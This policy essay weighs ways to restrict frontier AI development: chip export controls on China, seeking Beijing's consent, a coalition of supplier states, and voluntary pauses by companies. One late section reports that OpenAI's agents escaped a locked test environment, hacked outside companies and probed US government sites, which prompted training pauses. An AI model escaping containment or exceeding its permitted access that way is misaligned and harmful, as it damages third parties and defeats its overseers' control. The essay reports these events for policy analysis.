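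How much this matters depends on the size of the training run a restriction is meant to prevent. Amodei said the controls were never designed to stop a Chinese company from getting a few tens of thousands of chips, though they might stop it from getting a million. At the speed assumed earlier for MIRI's cap, a training run on 50,000 H100s would reach Belfield's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 23 days. Denying China new chips therefore cannot keep it below that threshold.

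Denying China chips works better against much larger runs. Belfield projected that a frontier run in 2030 could use 10²⁹ FLOP. Feith's figures imply that China has about two million H100-equivalents. Even if China used all of them for a single run, it would need about 19 months to reach that size. But if algorithms keep improving at the rate that Scher and colleagues estimate, two years later the same chips could produce an equally capable model in about two months. Training would take longer in practice, because no country can devote every chip to one model, but China would also be adding chips.

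Denying China advanced chips can therefore delay it, perhaps by a couple of years, but can't limit it permanently. Belfield argues that such chips are hard to stockpile. This matters for a country trying to stay at the frontier, but much less if the danger begins at a fixed level of capability, which a country using older chips can still reach later.

The coalition would have more control over chips that it rented out or could switch off remotely than over chips it simply sold. Chinese companies already train models on American chips in Southeast Asian data centers, because American export law covers the sale of chips but not access to them over the internet. Feith and Anthropic want to close this loophole. Amodei was less worried about rentals than about sales, because a supplier can cut off a rented chip instantly. The customer would still keep any model it had already trained. Belfield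 suggests that the coalition sell chips that slow down or stop unless they regularly receive a signed approval. This technology needs more development, and it would not affect chips that China already owns or that Huawei makes.

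## The case that China must consent

Other countries can refuse to sell chips to China, but limiting what China builds requires someone who can order Chinese companies to stop at the limit and punish those that don't. Only the Chinese government can do that. Several arguments for seeking Beijing's agreement follow from this, some much stronger than others.

### What suppliers cannot enforce

A shortage of chips slows a developer down but doesn't make it stop at any particular point. Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution researcher who testified to a House committee in April, put Chinese models several months or more behind the American leaders, even with the export controls in place. Chinese companies have saved computing power with designs that run only part of a model at a time and with less precise number formats. They have also used smuggled chips, data centers abroad and distillation.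 Chan concludes that the controls slow China in the near term but are unlikely to halt its progress in the long run.

Even strong supporters of denial accept that it is temporary. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defense think tank, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) cite estimates that the West's chokepoints have a half-life of five to ten years. MIRI's halt might have to last far longer than that, possibly for decades.

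The chips already in China, about two million H100-equivalents by Feith's figures, are a separate problem because no foreign government can make their owners register them, move them to monitored buildings or switch them off. According to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), the US Commerce Department even approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to about ten Chinese companies, up to 75,000 chips each. An H200 computes as fast as an H100, so full orders would have increased China's stock by more than a third. China's existing chips matter more to a ban on a fixed level of capability, which old chips can still reach, than to an effort to keep China behind.

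Open-weight models strengthen the case for consent, because one company's decision to publish affects every other country. Chan reports that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on platforms such as Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A coalition could ban such models in its own countries and deny Chinese companies the chips to train better ones. But people elsewhere would keep their copies, and only the Chinese government can forbid those companies to publish the models they still manage to train.

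Beijing would probably resist a request to restrict its open models. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, warn that China would see pressure over open models as a backdoor way to restrain its competitiveness. The United States officially encourages its own open models and doesn't restrict them, so it would be asking China to accept a rule it doesn't apply at home.

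Inspection also requires permission, since an outsider who finds a data center still can't see what its chips are computing. Belfield proposes building some of the control into the chips, but then China has to be willing to buy them. American rules issued in January 2026 require chips bound for China to pass through the United States for testing. Fudan University reports that this has heightened Chinese fears of tampering and hidden backdoors. Buyers would presumably worry more about a chip that stopped working without regular foreign approval.

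### How pressure changes incentives

Export controls also give China a reason to build its own supply chain. Chan writes that two sets of American measures greatly accelerated this effort. The first Trump administration cut Huawei off from TSMC and blocked sales of EUV machines to China, and the Biden administration restricted advanced chips and chipmaking tools in 2022 and 2023. Nvidia alone had at least 90 percent of China's AI chip market before 2023, but Chinese companies supplied 41 percent of it in 2025.

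This argument is weaker than it looks. In 2014, well before these controls, China set out to become a leader in every major part of the semiconductor industry by 2030, so it would have pursued self-sufficiency anyway. Its chipmakers' market share also rose partly because American law kept their best competitor out. And Chan attributes China's main near-term bottleneck, a lack of advanced factory capacity, to the restrictions on chipmaking machines. The controls have therefore made China more determined to produce chips while making it harder to do so. Controls on the chips themselves are the most likely to backfire, because customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia buy from Huawei instead.

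Another argument is that the coalition will not restrain its own companies unless China is bound too. American politicians already cite the race with China as a reason not to regulate. President Trump said in September 2026 that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the AI talks with China, has called the American lead the best defense against dangerous Chinese models.

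Washington has taken less burdensome measures without waiting for China. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes an executive order of June 2026 that encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to their most capable models before release. The same month, the government temporarily barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable 5 model. But the access is voluntary, and neither measure prevents a company from training a larger model. A country can require tests and reporting without falling far behind, so China's freedom to keep training larger models is a much bigger obstacle to a cap on training than to those requirements.

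### How Beijing sees the controls

China's government says it supports international rules for AI but objects to American control of the supply chain. In November 2026, a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry about an agreement on AI supply chains that the United States had signed with nine countries. The ministry's spokeswoman, Mao Ning, called AI the common wealth of all humanity and said that countries should not draw ideological lines or form closed, exclusive circles, according to *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (曾, 2026), a report by the state-run China News Service.

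A Fudan University analysis says that the American license conditions for H200 chips include a payment to the US government as well as the testing, and that Beijing could see accepting them as recognizing Washington's authority over the rules of the supply chain. The analysis predicts that China will talk about AI safety and supply-chain stability but won't accept "conditional approval" in place of fair market access. It also says China is unlikely to build critical computing infrastructure on foreign supplies that it considers insecure. These objections would be stronger against Belfield's chips agreement, which would make sales depend on China's compliance with standards for its own AI.

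In July 2025, Chinese Premier Li Qiang presented a global action plan for governing AI and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Dodge and Hochberg see this as an attempt to build an institution in which China sets the rules.

A more specific agenda appears in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster. The commentary, which draws on a conversation with someone involved in the Chinese negotiations, proposes that China and the United States first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They would then decide which incidents each must report, how quickly, and what happens if one fails to report. China would participate fully in wider discussions, and more countries would have a voice. The agenda would oblige China to report incidents but would not limit how large a model it may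 train.

How much a limit would hurt China depends on where it is set. Chan says that Chinese policymakers mainly want to spread AI through industries such as manufacturing and health care, and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence. A ban on superintelligence alone would leave most of that program intact, but MIRI's cap would disrupt much of it by stopping Chinese companies from training new models even as large as DeepSeek's R1.

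### Denial as a way to win consent

Supporters of export controls can reply that the controls themselves may persuade China to agree. Bessent said in May that China was interested in discussing guardrails because the United States was ahead. Replying to a critic, a Plan A author at the AI Futures Project similarly argues that the side falling behind generally has more reason to want a deal. Dodge and Hochberg also think China wants AI arms control partly because it is behind, though they treat this as a reason to refuse.

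Events in 2026 give the reply some support. MacCarthy and Schonander cite Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, who argues that even tighter export controls would not rule out cooperation with China on safety. In November, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including rented chips in other countries, three days before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. The meeting went ahead, and Xi called for more coordination on AI risks. But China gives up little by talking about risks, so this doesn't show that it would accept a limit under the same pressure.

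The offer of chips has been a weak incentive for China so far. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said that China had ordered few H200s while it tried to build its own chips (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). China might respond differently to an offer of Nvidia's best chips without the payment and the testing. But such a trade has little support in Washington. McGuire wants export controls kept out of the safety talks, and MacCarthy and Schonander say that the United States should not even consider trading better chips for restraint on open models.

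Supporters can also reply that a large lead would make restraint easier for the United States, but that its lead may be too small. Fudan University cites Stanford's finding that in March 2026 the best American model scored only 2.7 percent higher than the best Chinese one on Arena, a ranking based on users' preferences. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an essay critical of Plan A, puts the lead at perhaps eight months and leaves open whether it will grow. The Plan A author who replied to it accepts that China would have less reason to want a deal if it caught up, but thinks the United States, which also has to agree, would then have more.

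### Whether either side would keep a deal

Other critics doubt that China would consent or that its consent would be worth much. Friedman argues that Plan A attracts China by offering access to American algorithms and time to catch up, the terms Washington is most likely to reject. Beijing would see a deal that kept a decisive American advantage as containment. Better monitoring can't resolve this conflict, because detecting violations doesn't give a state a reason to keep obeying a rule after its leaders or its relative power have changed.

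By Friedman's account, Plan A's authors individually give the plan a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening, and their analysis puts the chance that the agreement collapses or becomes seriously impaired within ten years at roughly 48 percent. If the second estimate assumes that the deal has begun, the chance that it both happens and lasts a decade without serious impairment is about 2 to 8 percent. The risk of collapse is a more serious objection than the low chance of adoption. A recommendation can be sound even if governments will probably ignore it, but Forethought warns about the race that could follow a collapse.

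Friedman expects domestic obstacles in both countries. Chinese leaders might understand the dangers of AI and still prefer weaker systems under their own control to inspections that expose research and constrain the military. An American president can't impose the plan alone, because private companies own the laboratories and data centers, Congress controls legislation and spending, and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent. China would also have reason to doubt an American promise, since the Trump administration abandoned the previous administration's diffusion rule within months.

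The critical essay focuses more on how the two governments would settle disputes. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning while it works. American regulators want to ban the method and Chinese regulators think it is fine, so the two presidents bargain and threaten each other until Xi accepts a ban that binds both countries. The essay argues that no government would leave its data centers vulnerable to a rival without first agreeing on a procedure for settling such disputes, like the World Trade Organization's for trade. A country whose economy depended less on AI chips might even gain by disabling everyone's. Plan A replies that openness about research and mutual vulnerability would still be a significant improvement on the present, and invites better proposals. This reply addresses whether the deal would help, but doesn't explain why either government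 would sign it.

Dodge and Hochberg reject AI arms control. They argue that arms control works by counting and capping weapons, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology. The same model can write a legal brief and a phishing campaign, with no change that an inspector could see. They also expect China to cheat while American law holds American companies to the terms, and they cite German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations of nuclear agreements. According to a note at the end of the article, Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the section that contains the counting argument, based on ideas from one author's conversation with it.

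The counting argument works better against rules on how people use AI than against caps on training. Inspectors could count chips, and the number of chips limits how large a training run can be, but they could not count phishing campaigns. Friedman rejects Plan A but accepts that large data centers and advanced chip production are easier to observe than ordinary software development.

The article's evidence of evasion also weakens the case for its own alternative. Dodge and Hochberg point to an alleged fraud in Singapore over the destination of servers with restricted chips, and to at least eleven Chinese entities that sought such chips through cloud services. They treat these cases as signs that nobody could enforce an AI treaty, but both concern the export controls they would rely on instead. They also do not want to deny China chips in order to support a restriction, since they think the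 United States should build AI as quickly as possible. If they are right about China, a restriction is hopeless, but that does not show that controlling the chip supply could replace China's consent.

### The official talks

The talks between Washington and Beijing have much smaller aims than Plan A or MIRI's treaty. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year President Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. A planned second round did not take place after Trump returned to office.

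Trump and Xi revived the idea in Beijing in May 2026, but the two governments described the result differently. China's Foreign Ministry announced that the leaders had agreed to launch a government-to-government dialogue on AI. Asia Society notes that Washington issued no parallel statement. Trump said he and Xi had talked about "possibly working together for guardrails." Bessent spoke of a protocol on best practices that would keep powerful models away from "non-state actors," such as criminal and terrorist groups. The American version mainly concerned threats from third parties, which the two governments could address without restraining themselves.

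The dialogue began as part of trade negotiations. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng discussed AI at economic talks in New York on September 20, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism.

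Xi visited Washington later that week. The two governments agreed to hold another round of talks in November and create a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, while China's State Council called them an "AI Dialogue." CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said both leaders had agreed to use Trump's preferred term. The two governments' wording was otherwise similar and promised only an exchange of views on risks and benefits. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements still did not explain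 who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

More importantly, accounts of the Shenzhen meeting on November 19 differ on whether the leaders agreed to limit military uses of AI. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua that Xiong edited for another outlet, includes no such agreement. According to that report, Xi called for coordination against AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control. Without a joint text, it is hard to tell how far Xi committed himself. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the two expect to meet again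 at the G20 summit in Miami in December, with their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved.

American experts disagree about how ambitious the dialogue should be. McGuire wants agreements that would place some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. MacCarthy and Schonander think this is too ambitious for now. They would have technical experts share methods for testing models and reducing risks, with neither side's actions depending on the other's. Friedman would start with obligations that are narrow and easy to reverse, such as notifications, visits to declared civilian data centers and some relief from export controls.

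Asia Society identifies a practical obstacle to all of these, which is that few officials in either country have both the expertise to evaluate advanced models and the authority to act on the results. The main American testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, relies on voluntary arrangements with companies and can't block a release. The White House forced out the center's new director in April after four days. China also lacks an evaluator with clear authority. Asia Society expects the process to take at least one or two years and to produce narrow confidence-building measures, probably beginning with cybersecurity and the misuse of biology.

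On November 30, Britain announced that it would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a broader agreement, a "Manchester Compact" on AI covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Both the United States and China belong to the G20, and Xi's language about human control is close to Britain's. American agreement may be harder to get, since Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI when he was in Shenzhen (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Even if both countries signed, the compact as announced would not cap training or computing power.

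## The case for a coalition of supplier states without either great power

American AI companies depend on chips from Taiwan, memory from South Korea and chipmaking machines from the Netherlands and Japan. China depends on some of the same suppliers, though less than it did before the export controls. Writers on AI policy often call these countries middle powers, because they have large economies but little chance of leading in AI. Some people want them to use their place in the supply chain to restrain both the United States and China, without waiting for either to agree.

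*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) explains why supplier states might form a coalition without either superpower. If the superpowers race to build superintelligence, the paper predicts that one will gain permanent dominance, a losing country will attack the leader, or someone will lose control of the AI. A middle power can't prevent any of this alone. It could ally itself with one superpower and hope, which the paper calls the "Vassal's Wager." But its patron would then have to win the race, keep control of the AI, avoid a major war and keep respecting its ally's sovereignty when nobody could force it to. A government that accepts this reasoning has a selfish reason to stop both superpowers.

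### A treaty that starts without the superpowers

In a follow-up paper, two AI safety organizations, Conjecture and ControlAI, propose an agreement for such a coalition. They want every country to eventually accept a verification system like the one in Articles IV to IX of MIRI's draft treaty. MIRI assumes that the United States and China will be founding members, whereas the coalition agreement is meant to give them a reason to join.

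Members would first control exports of AI hardware and software to countries outside the verification system and restrict imports of AI services from them. A country with no chip industry could contribute by restricting these imports. The proposal cites as a precedent the Chemical Weapons Convention, which forbids its members to trade certain chemicals with non-members.

The coalition's penalties would increase as a non-member's AI research became more dangerous, from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. The agreement would state in advance which research triggers each penalty, so non-members would know what to expect. All members would impose the penalties together, so a superpower that wanted to retaliate would have to spread its efforts over the whole coalition. In extreme cases, members could treat the research as equivalent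 to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defense.

The drafters accept that this departs from custom. They argue that nuclear powers can deter one another indefinitely, whereas a country that automates AI research might gain a lead that only grows. Britain and France have nuclear weapons, but *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* calls nuclear threats a very shaky deterrent in this case, because the red lines would be vague and the response could not be gradual.

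The drafters recommend that the agreement take effect only when its members have at least 20 percent of the world's GDP and 20 percent of its population. This would let governments sign without provoking a superpower while the coalition was still weak. The supplier states could not meet the population condition by themselves, because the European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan produce roughly a quarter of world GDP but have less than a tenth of the world's people. They would need either India or several countries the size of Indonesia or Brazil to join. The agreement would therefore depend on the consent of governments that have little part in chipmaking, the source of the coalition's power.

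The drafters expect each new member to add to the disadvantages of staying out. Eventually, one superpower could seriously harm the other by joining, and the last holdout would be isolated from the rest of the world. This is the most speculative step, because the first superpower to join would have to accept limits and inspections while its rival was still free to race. China might have more reason to go first because it is behind, but America's allies would then be enforcing an embargo against the United States alongside China.

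The drafters think diplomacy and economic pressure might be enough if the coalition forms early. Once a superpower believes superintelligence is close, it may accept enormous temporary losses for a chance at total victory. One drafter hopes harsh economic measures would at least slow the superpowers' programs, giving middle powers time to prepare a military deterrent.

### Chips in exchange for access

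A plan from Forethought relies on many of the same suppliers, but aims instead to preserve middle powers' independence and their access to the best AI. Its author expects someone to build superintelligence, probably American companies. Under the plan, the middle powers would keep supplying the United States with chips and help it compete with China. In return, they would get frontier AI on the same commercial terms as American companies, and comparable access for their armed forces.

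If Washington refused, the allies would threaten to sell their chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. The author admits that no government would seriously consider this today. Later, the allies might also demand kill switches on American data centers, so that the United States could not safely cut them off once it had superintelligence.

The plan includes a pause only as a fallback. If the United States seemed about to dominate the world, middle powers would first demand a slowdown. Forethought thinks the United States might refuse, and a slowdown would only gain time. Middle powers would also demand that any superintelligence be designed to refuse to attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty. This would be very hard to verify, because inspectors would have to establish that no government could ever retrain, replace or switch off the AI.

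In *The Future's Not Set*, the blogger guywj also wants middle powers to pool their chokepoints in return for access. He presents this as a cheap first step compared with building a frontier AI company outside the United States, which might cost $500 billion. If the coalition fell apart, its members would find out before spending that money.

Neither plan for access would do much to restrict AI. A supplier that carried out its threat would leave unrestricted developers with fewer chips under the Conjecture and ControlAI agreement, but would send the chips to China under Forethought's plan. If the threat worked, American developers would keep their supply and gain foreign customers.

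### The Dutch negotiations of 2022 to 2024

The Netherlands should be the strongest example of this kind of leverage, since ASML is the only maker of EUV machines. Dylan's *Challenges to Chokepoints* tests the idea through interviews with senior former American and Dutch officials who had negotiated over immersion DUV machines, an older type that can still print fairly advanced chips. The United States wanted the Dutch to stop selling the better models to China, which accounted for 45 percent of ASML's immersion DUV sales in 2023.

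In October 2022, the United States restricted its own companies' sales of chipmaking equipment to China. It reached an unpublished deal with the Netherlands in January 2023, and that June the Dutch government began to require licenses to export ASML's most precise immersion machines. In October 2023, the United States claimed authority over some less precise models, although ASML makes them in the Netherlands. The Dutch adopted a matching rule in September 2024, which returned the licensing decisions to their own government.

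The Dutch seemed to do rather well. The United States had hurt its own toolmakers first, and an American official publicly called this a "down payment" toward allied cooperation. ASML also had months to keep selling, and reportedly shipped 21 immersion machines to China in October 2023 and 16 more in November.

Dylan's interviews suggest the opposite. Washington would not have restricted its own companies unless it expected to damage Chinese chip production, and the two sides had settled the timetable in advance. When American officials discovered how many machines ASML was shipping, they complained, and the Dutch revoked licenses in January 2024.

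Throughout the talks, the United States could have used its foreign direct product rule, which lets it control goods made abroad with American technology or software. One former official called it a "pistol on the table." The former American officials gave several reasons for not using it sooner, above all the Biden administration's commitment to its alliances. Some had also worried that foreign companies would redesign their products to avoid American parts. None of the officials mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation.

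This is good evidence that owning a chokepoint does not by itself intimidate Washington, but weaker evidence about a coalition. The interviews cover one negotiation, and former officials may not like to admit that a small ally worried them. The Dutch were deciding how far to go along with an American request, and never threatened to withhold machines from the United States. Nobody has seen how Washington would respond to an explicit threat from several suppliers at once. But Washington's restraint depended largely on how much one administration valued its allies, so a later administration might use the rule much sooner.

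Dylan concludes that a supplier has real leverage only if the great power can't easily replace its product, would lose more than the supplier from a cut, and can't force it to back down by retaliating. ASML's EUV machines are hard to replace, but the company makes them under a license from the US Department of Energy, and their light source comes from its subsidiary in San Diego. Casteels (2026), in *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control*, adds that Europe provided less than 1 percent of ASML's revenue in 2025. ASML's customers are almost all in Asia and the United States.

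The United States also depends on the supplier states, since the mirrors in an EUV machine come only from Zeiss in Germany. It could stop ASML from making the machines, but it could not soon make them itself.

### How soon a cut in supply would bite

A supplier coalition could stop new chips from reaching the United States fairly quickly, but the chips already there would keep working. Epoch AI estimates that the United States has 72 percent of the world's AI computing power, which would be about 12 million H100-equivalents. Belfield projected that a frontier training run in 2030 would use 10²⁹ FLOP. At the speed assumed earlier for training runs, all of these chips together could complete that run in about three months. A quarter of them could do it in just over a year, so even a complete embargo would not prevent it.

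An embargo would do more to slow growth. World AI computing capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year. If American capacity would otherwise have grown at that pace, a complete cutoff would leave the country with under 40 percent of its expected capacity after one year and about 15 percent after two. Scher and colleagues estimate that better algorithms let the same chips do three times as much each year. That would make up some of the difference, although this progress would probably slow too if researchers had fewer chips for experiments.

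The delay also depends on what the coalition withholds. Taiwan could have the fastest effect by stopping shipments of finished processors, though TSMC's American plant might keep running for a time. South Korea could cut off most of the high-bandwidth memory. Micron, an American company, makes its high-bandwidth memory in Taiwan and Japan, so those two governments could stop most of the rest. A Dutch ban on exporting new chipmaking machines would work more slowly, because factories could keep using the ones they have. Withdrawing ASML's engineers would do more damage, since keeping an EUV machine running takes skills learned on the job. But this would first harm Taiwan, another coalition member, because most of the factories that make leading AI chips are there.

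The same embargo would also affect the United States and China differently, because the coalition has less left to withhold from China. Existing export controls already deny China EUV machines and many of the best chips. The coalition could still stop servicing China's immersion machines or restrict materials. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, reports that Germany and South Korea purify about 69 percent of the silicon for China. Even with these measures, the United States would probably lose much more at first, and Washington would see the embargo as help for China.

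Both countries would meanwhile look for substitutes. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* predicts that the superpowers would build their own supply chains in "a handful of years." Liu describes a small precedent from 2019, when Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea, and South Korea then developed its own suppliers. In *The Limits of Leverage*, guywj compares a chokepoint to a bee's sting, which can be used only once. An embargo might therefore gain a few years. That time would be valuable if the superpowers used it to negotiate, but the restriction would not last.

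### Whether the coalition could hold together

The United States could retaliate faster than an embargo could hurt it. In June 2026, a US order cut Europeans off from Anthropic's newest models for nearly three weeks. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) says that even a much milder coalition that only pooled its members' AI projects might face threats over advanced chips, cloud contracts, tariffs and security ties. Japan's Noetra project, which is developing AI for robots and factories, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips. Taiwan relies on American weapons and the prospect of American help to deter a Chinese attack, and South Korea and Japan host American troops.

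The United States could restore most of its supply by winning back only two members, Taiwan for processors and South Korea for memory. It would not need the Netherlands until factories in allied countries needed new machines. Taiwan and South Korea also depend heavily on American protection, which would weaken the coalition.

One of the drafters, replying online, called this objection a good point and said the first version of the agreement had not addressed it. He suggested very heavy penalties for members that defect. He also thought leaders would need to believe deeply in the dangers of superintelligence, since the United States could easily buy off governments with shallower motives. A government that expected even the best outcome to leave its country under permanent American domination would be much harder to tempt.

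Penalties might work inside the European Union, where a defector would have a lot of trade to lose. In *Chips Act 2.0 and beyond*, Schenk (2026) proposes moving export controls from national governments to the EU so that the Netherlands would not face retaliation alone. Taiwan and South Korea have no comparable union to punish or protect them. The other members would also have to impose the penalties while under American pressure themselves.

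The supplier governments show little sign of having the convictions the drafters want. Japan, South Korea and the EU have joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains, and Brookings advises middle powers not to use their exports to apply pressure.

Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, calls the Conjecture and ControlAI paper admirably honest about what stopping the superpowers would take. But he thinks states could not be persuaded to adopt its plan, because it gives members no way to back down and rewards them richly for defecting. He accepts that countries in the chip supply chain have real leverage, but calls using it "economically suicidal." He writes that they might still try to halt AI development if the next few years went badly enough for them. That could be too late, because the paper's drafters expect economic pressure to lose much of its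 force once a superpower thinks superintelligence is within reach.

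## Firms as the parties to be covered

A restriction could also start with companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. A rule that bound those five would cover far more computing power than a treaty among every country except the United States, since only about 28 percent is outside the United States.

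The companies could adopt such a rule themselves, or a government could impose it on them. OpenAI has promised to work with other leading developers on voluntary standards "with or without government support." Some lawmakers also want companies to act first. In a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws wrote that coordination to pace AI development was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. An earlier paper, *Coordinated Pausing*, proposed that leading developers stop together when tests reveal dangerous capabilities, and cited a survey in which 93 percent of 51 experts thought a developer should pause in that case.

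### Owners, users and developers

The 71 percent figure is based on who owns the computing power, and two of the most important developers own very little of it. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, or about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Anthropic probably used a million or more, and xAI, now part of SpaceX, 600,000 to 700,000. Google and Meta own more chips than any of these, but use many of them to serve cloud customers and choose what people see in their feeds. Together, the five developers probably used less than half the world total. These estimates of use are rougher than those of ownership.

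A cap on training has to bind developers, because they decide how large a run to start. Companies that own the chips can act as a check on developers. A cloud company knows when a customer has rented 50,000 chips for several weeks, and it can switch them off. But Google, Meta and xAI train largely on their own chips, so there is no outside cloud company to notice a large run.

The lists also change quickly. In 2026, xAI agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 data center to Anthropic. The data center holds about 300,000 H100-equivalents, which could reach Belfield's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in about four days at the speed assumed earlier. A register of users would have needed updating after the deal, even though the owner stayed the same.

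A rule on running models would have to cover many more firms. Microsoft and Amazon offer OpenAI's models to their own cloud customers on computers that OpenAI doesn't control. More than half of the world's AI computing power is probably used outside the five leading developers, and some of it runs open-weight models.

A rule on chip sales would bind chip designers such as Nvidia. It might still miss the chips Google designs for itself, which provide almost four million of Google's five million H100-equivalents, or about a fifth of the world total. To cover those chips, the rule would have to apply when TSMC delivers them, before any sale to a data center.

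AI developers may soon use a larger share of the world's computing power. Epoch AI gives an example in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 percent and quadruple their own computing power each year while the world total triples. They would have about 80 percent within five years. A rule for those two companies would then cover most of the world's AI chips, but the computing power left uncovered would be dozens of times the world's total at the start.

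### Promises between rivals

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. A week later, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which later passed 1,300 signatures. *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace automated AI research, in which AI systems build better ones.

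Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter and that Amodei signed it, while xAI was conspicuously missing. On an early count, the signatories made up about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's.

The signatories did not yet ask anyone to slow down, and the letter did not commit their employers to anything. They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all held back, but each does better by going ahead whatever the others do. The think tank IFP found the word "pacing" vague and would set thresholds for the riskiest kinds of automated research. A developer that crossed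 one would have incentives to move staff and chips into safety work or into spreading existing AI.

OpenAI did stop alone despite the pressure. It reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. News of the pause came out hours after the company disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). OpenAI said it would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again as other problems emerged.

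After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks and put its largest run on hold. The pause is good evidence that a company will stop to repair its own systems, since another escape would have hurt OpenAI more than its rivals. It is weaker evidence that a company will hold back a model that seems to work. One company's pause also does not oblige others to follow. Anthropic said that it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

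Anthropic changed its position within weeks. In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must improve their models' capabilities more slowly, and warned that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom. In November, he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

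This is better evidence of voluntary restraint than OpenAI's pause, but Anthropic's own rules also show how much competition limits such restraint. Amodei wants a law that would make all developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days for itself, which is about a sixth to a quarter as long. Fear of investors may not be the main reason for the shorter wait, since Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news, though one morning's trading is weak evidence.

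Little holds a company to a promise to stop once a rival goes ahead. If the company breaks its promise, its employees may protest or leave and its reputation may suffer, but if it stops, its customers can go to the rival. Anthropic has already replaced an unconditional promise to pause with promises that depend on what its competitors do. Conditional promises are easier to keep because no company falls behind while everyone complies. But they require each company to know what the others are training, which those companies have commercial reasons to keep secret.

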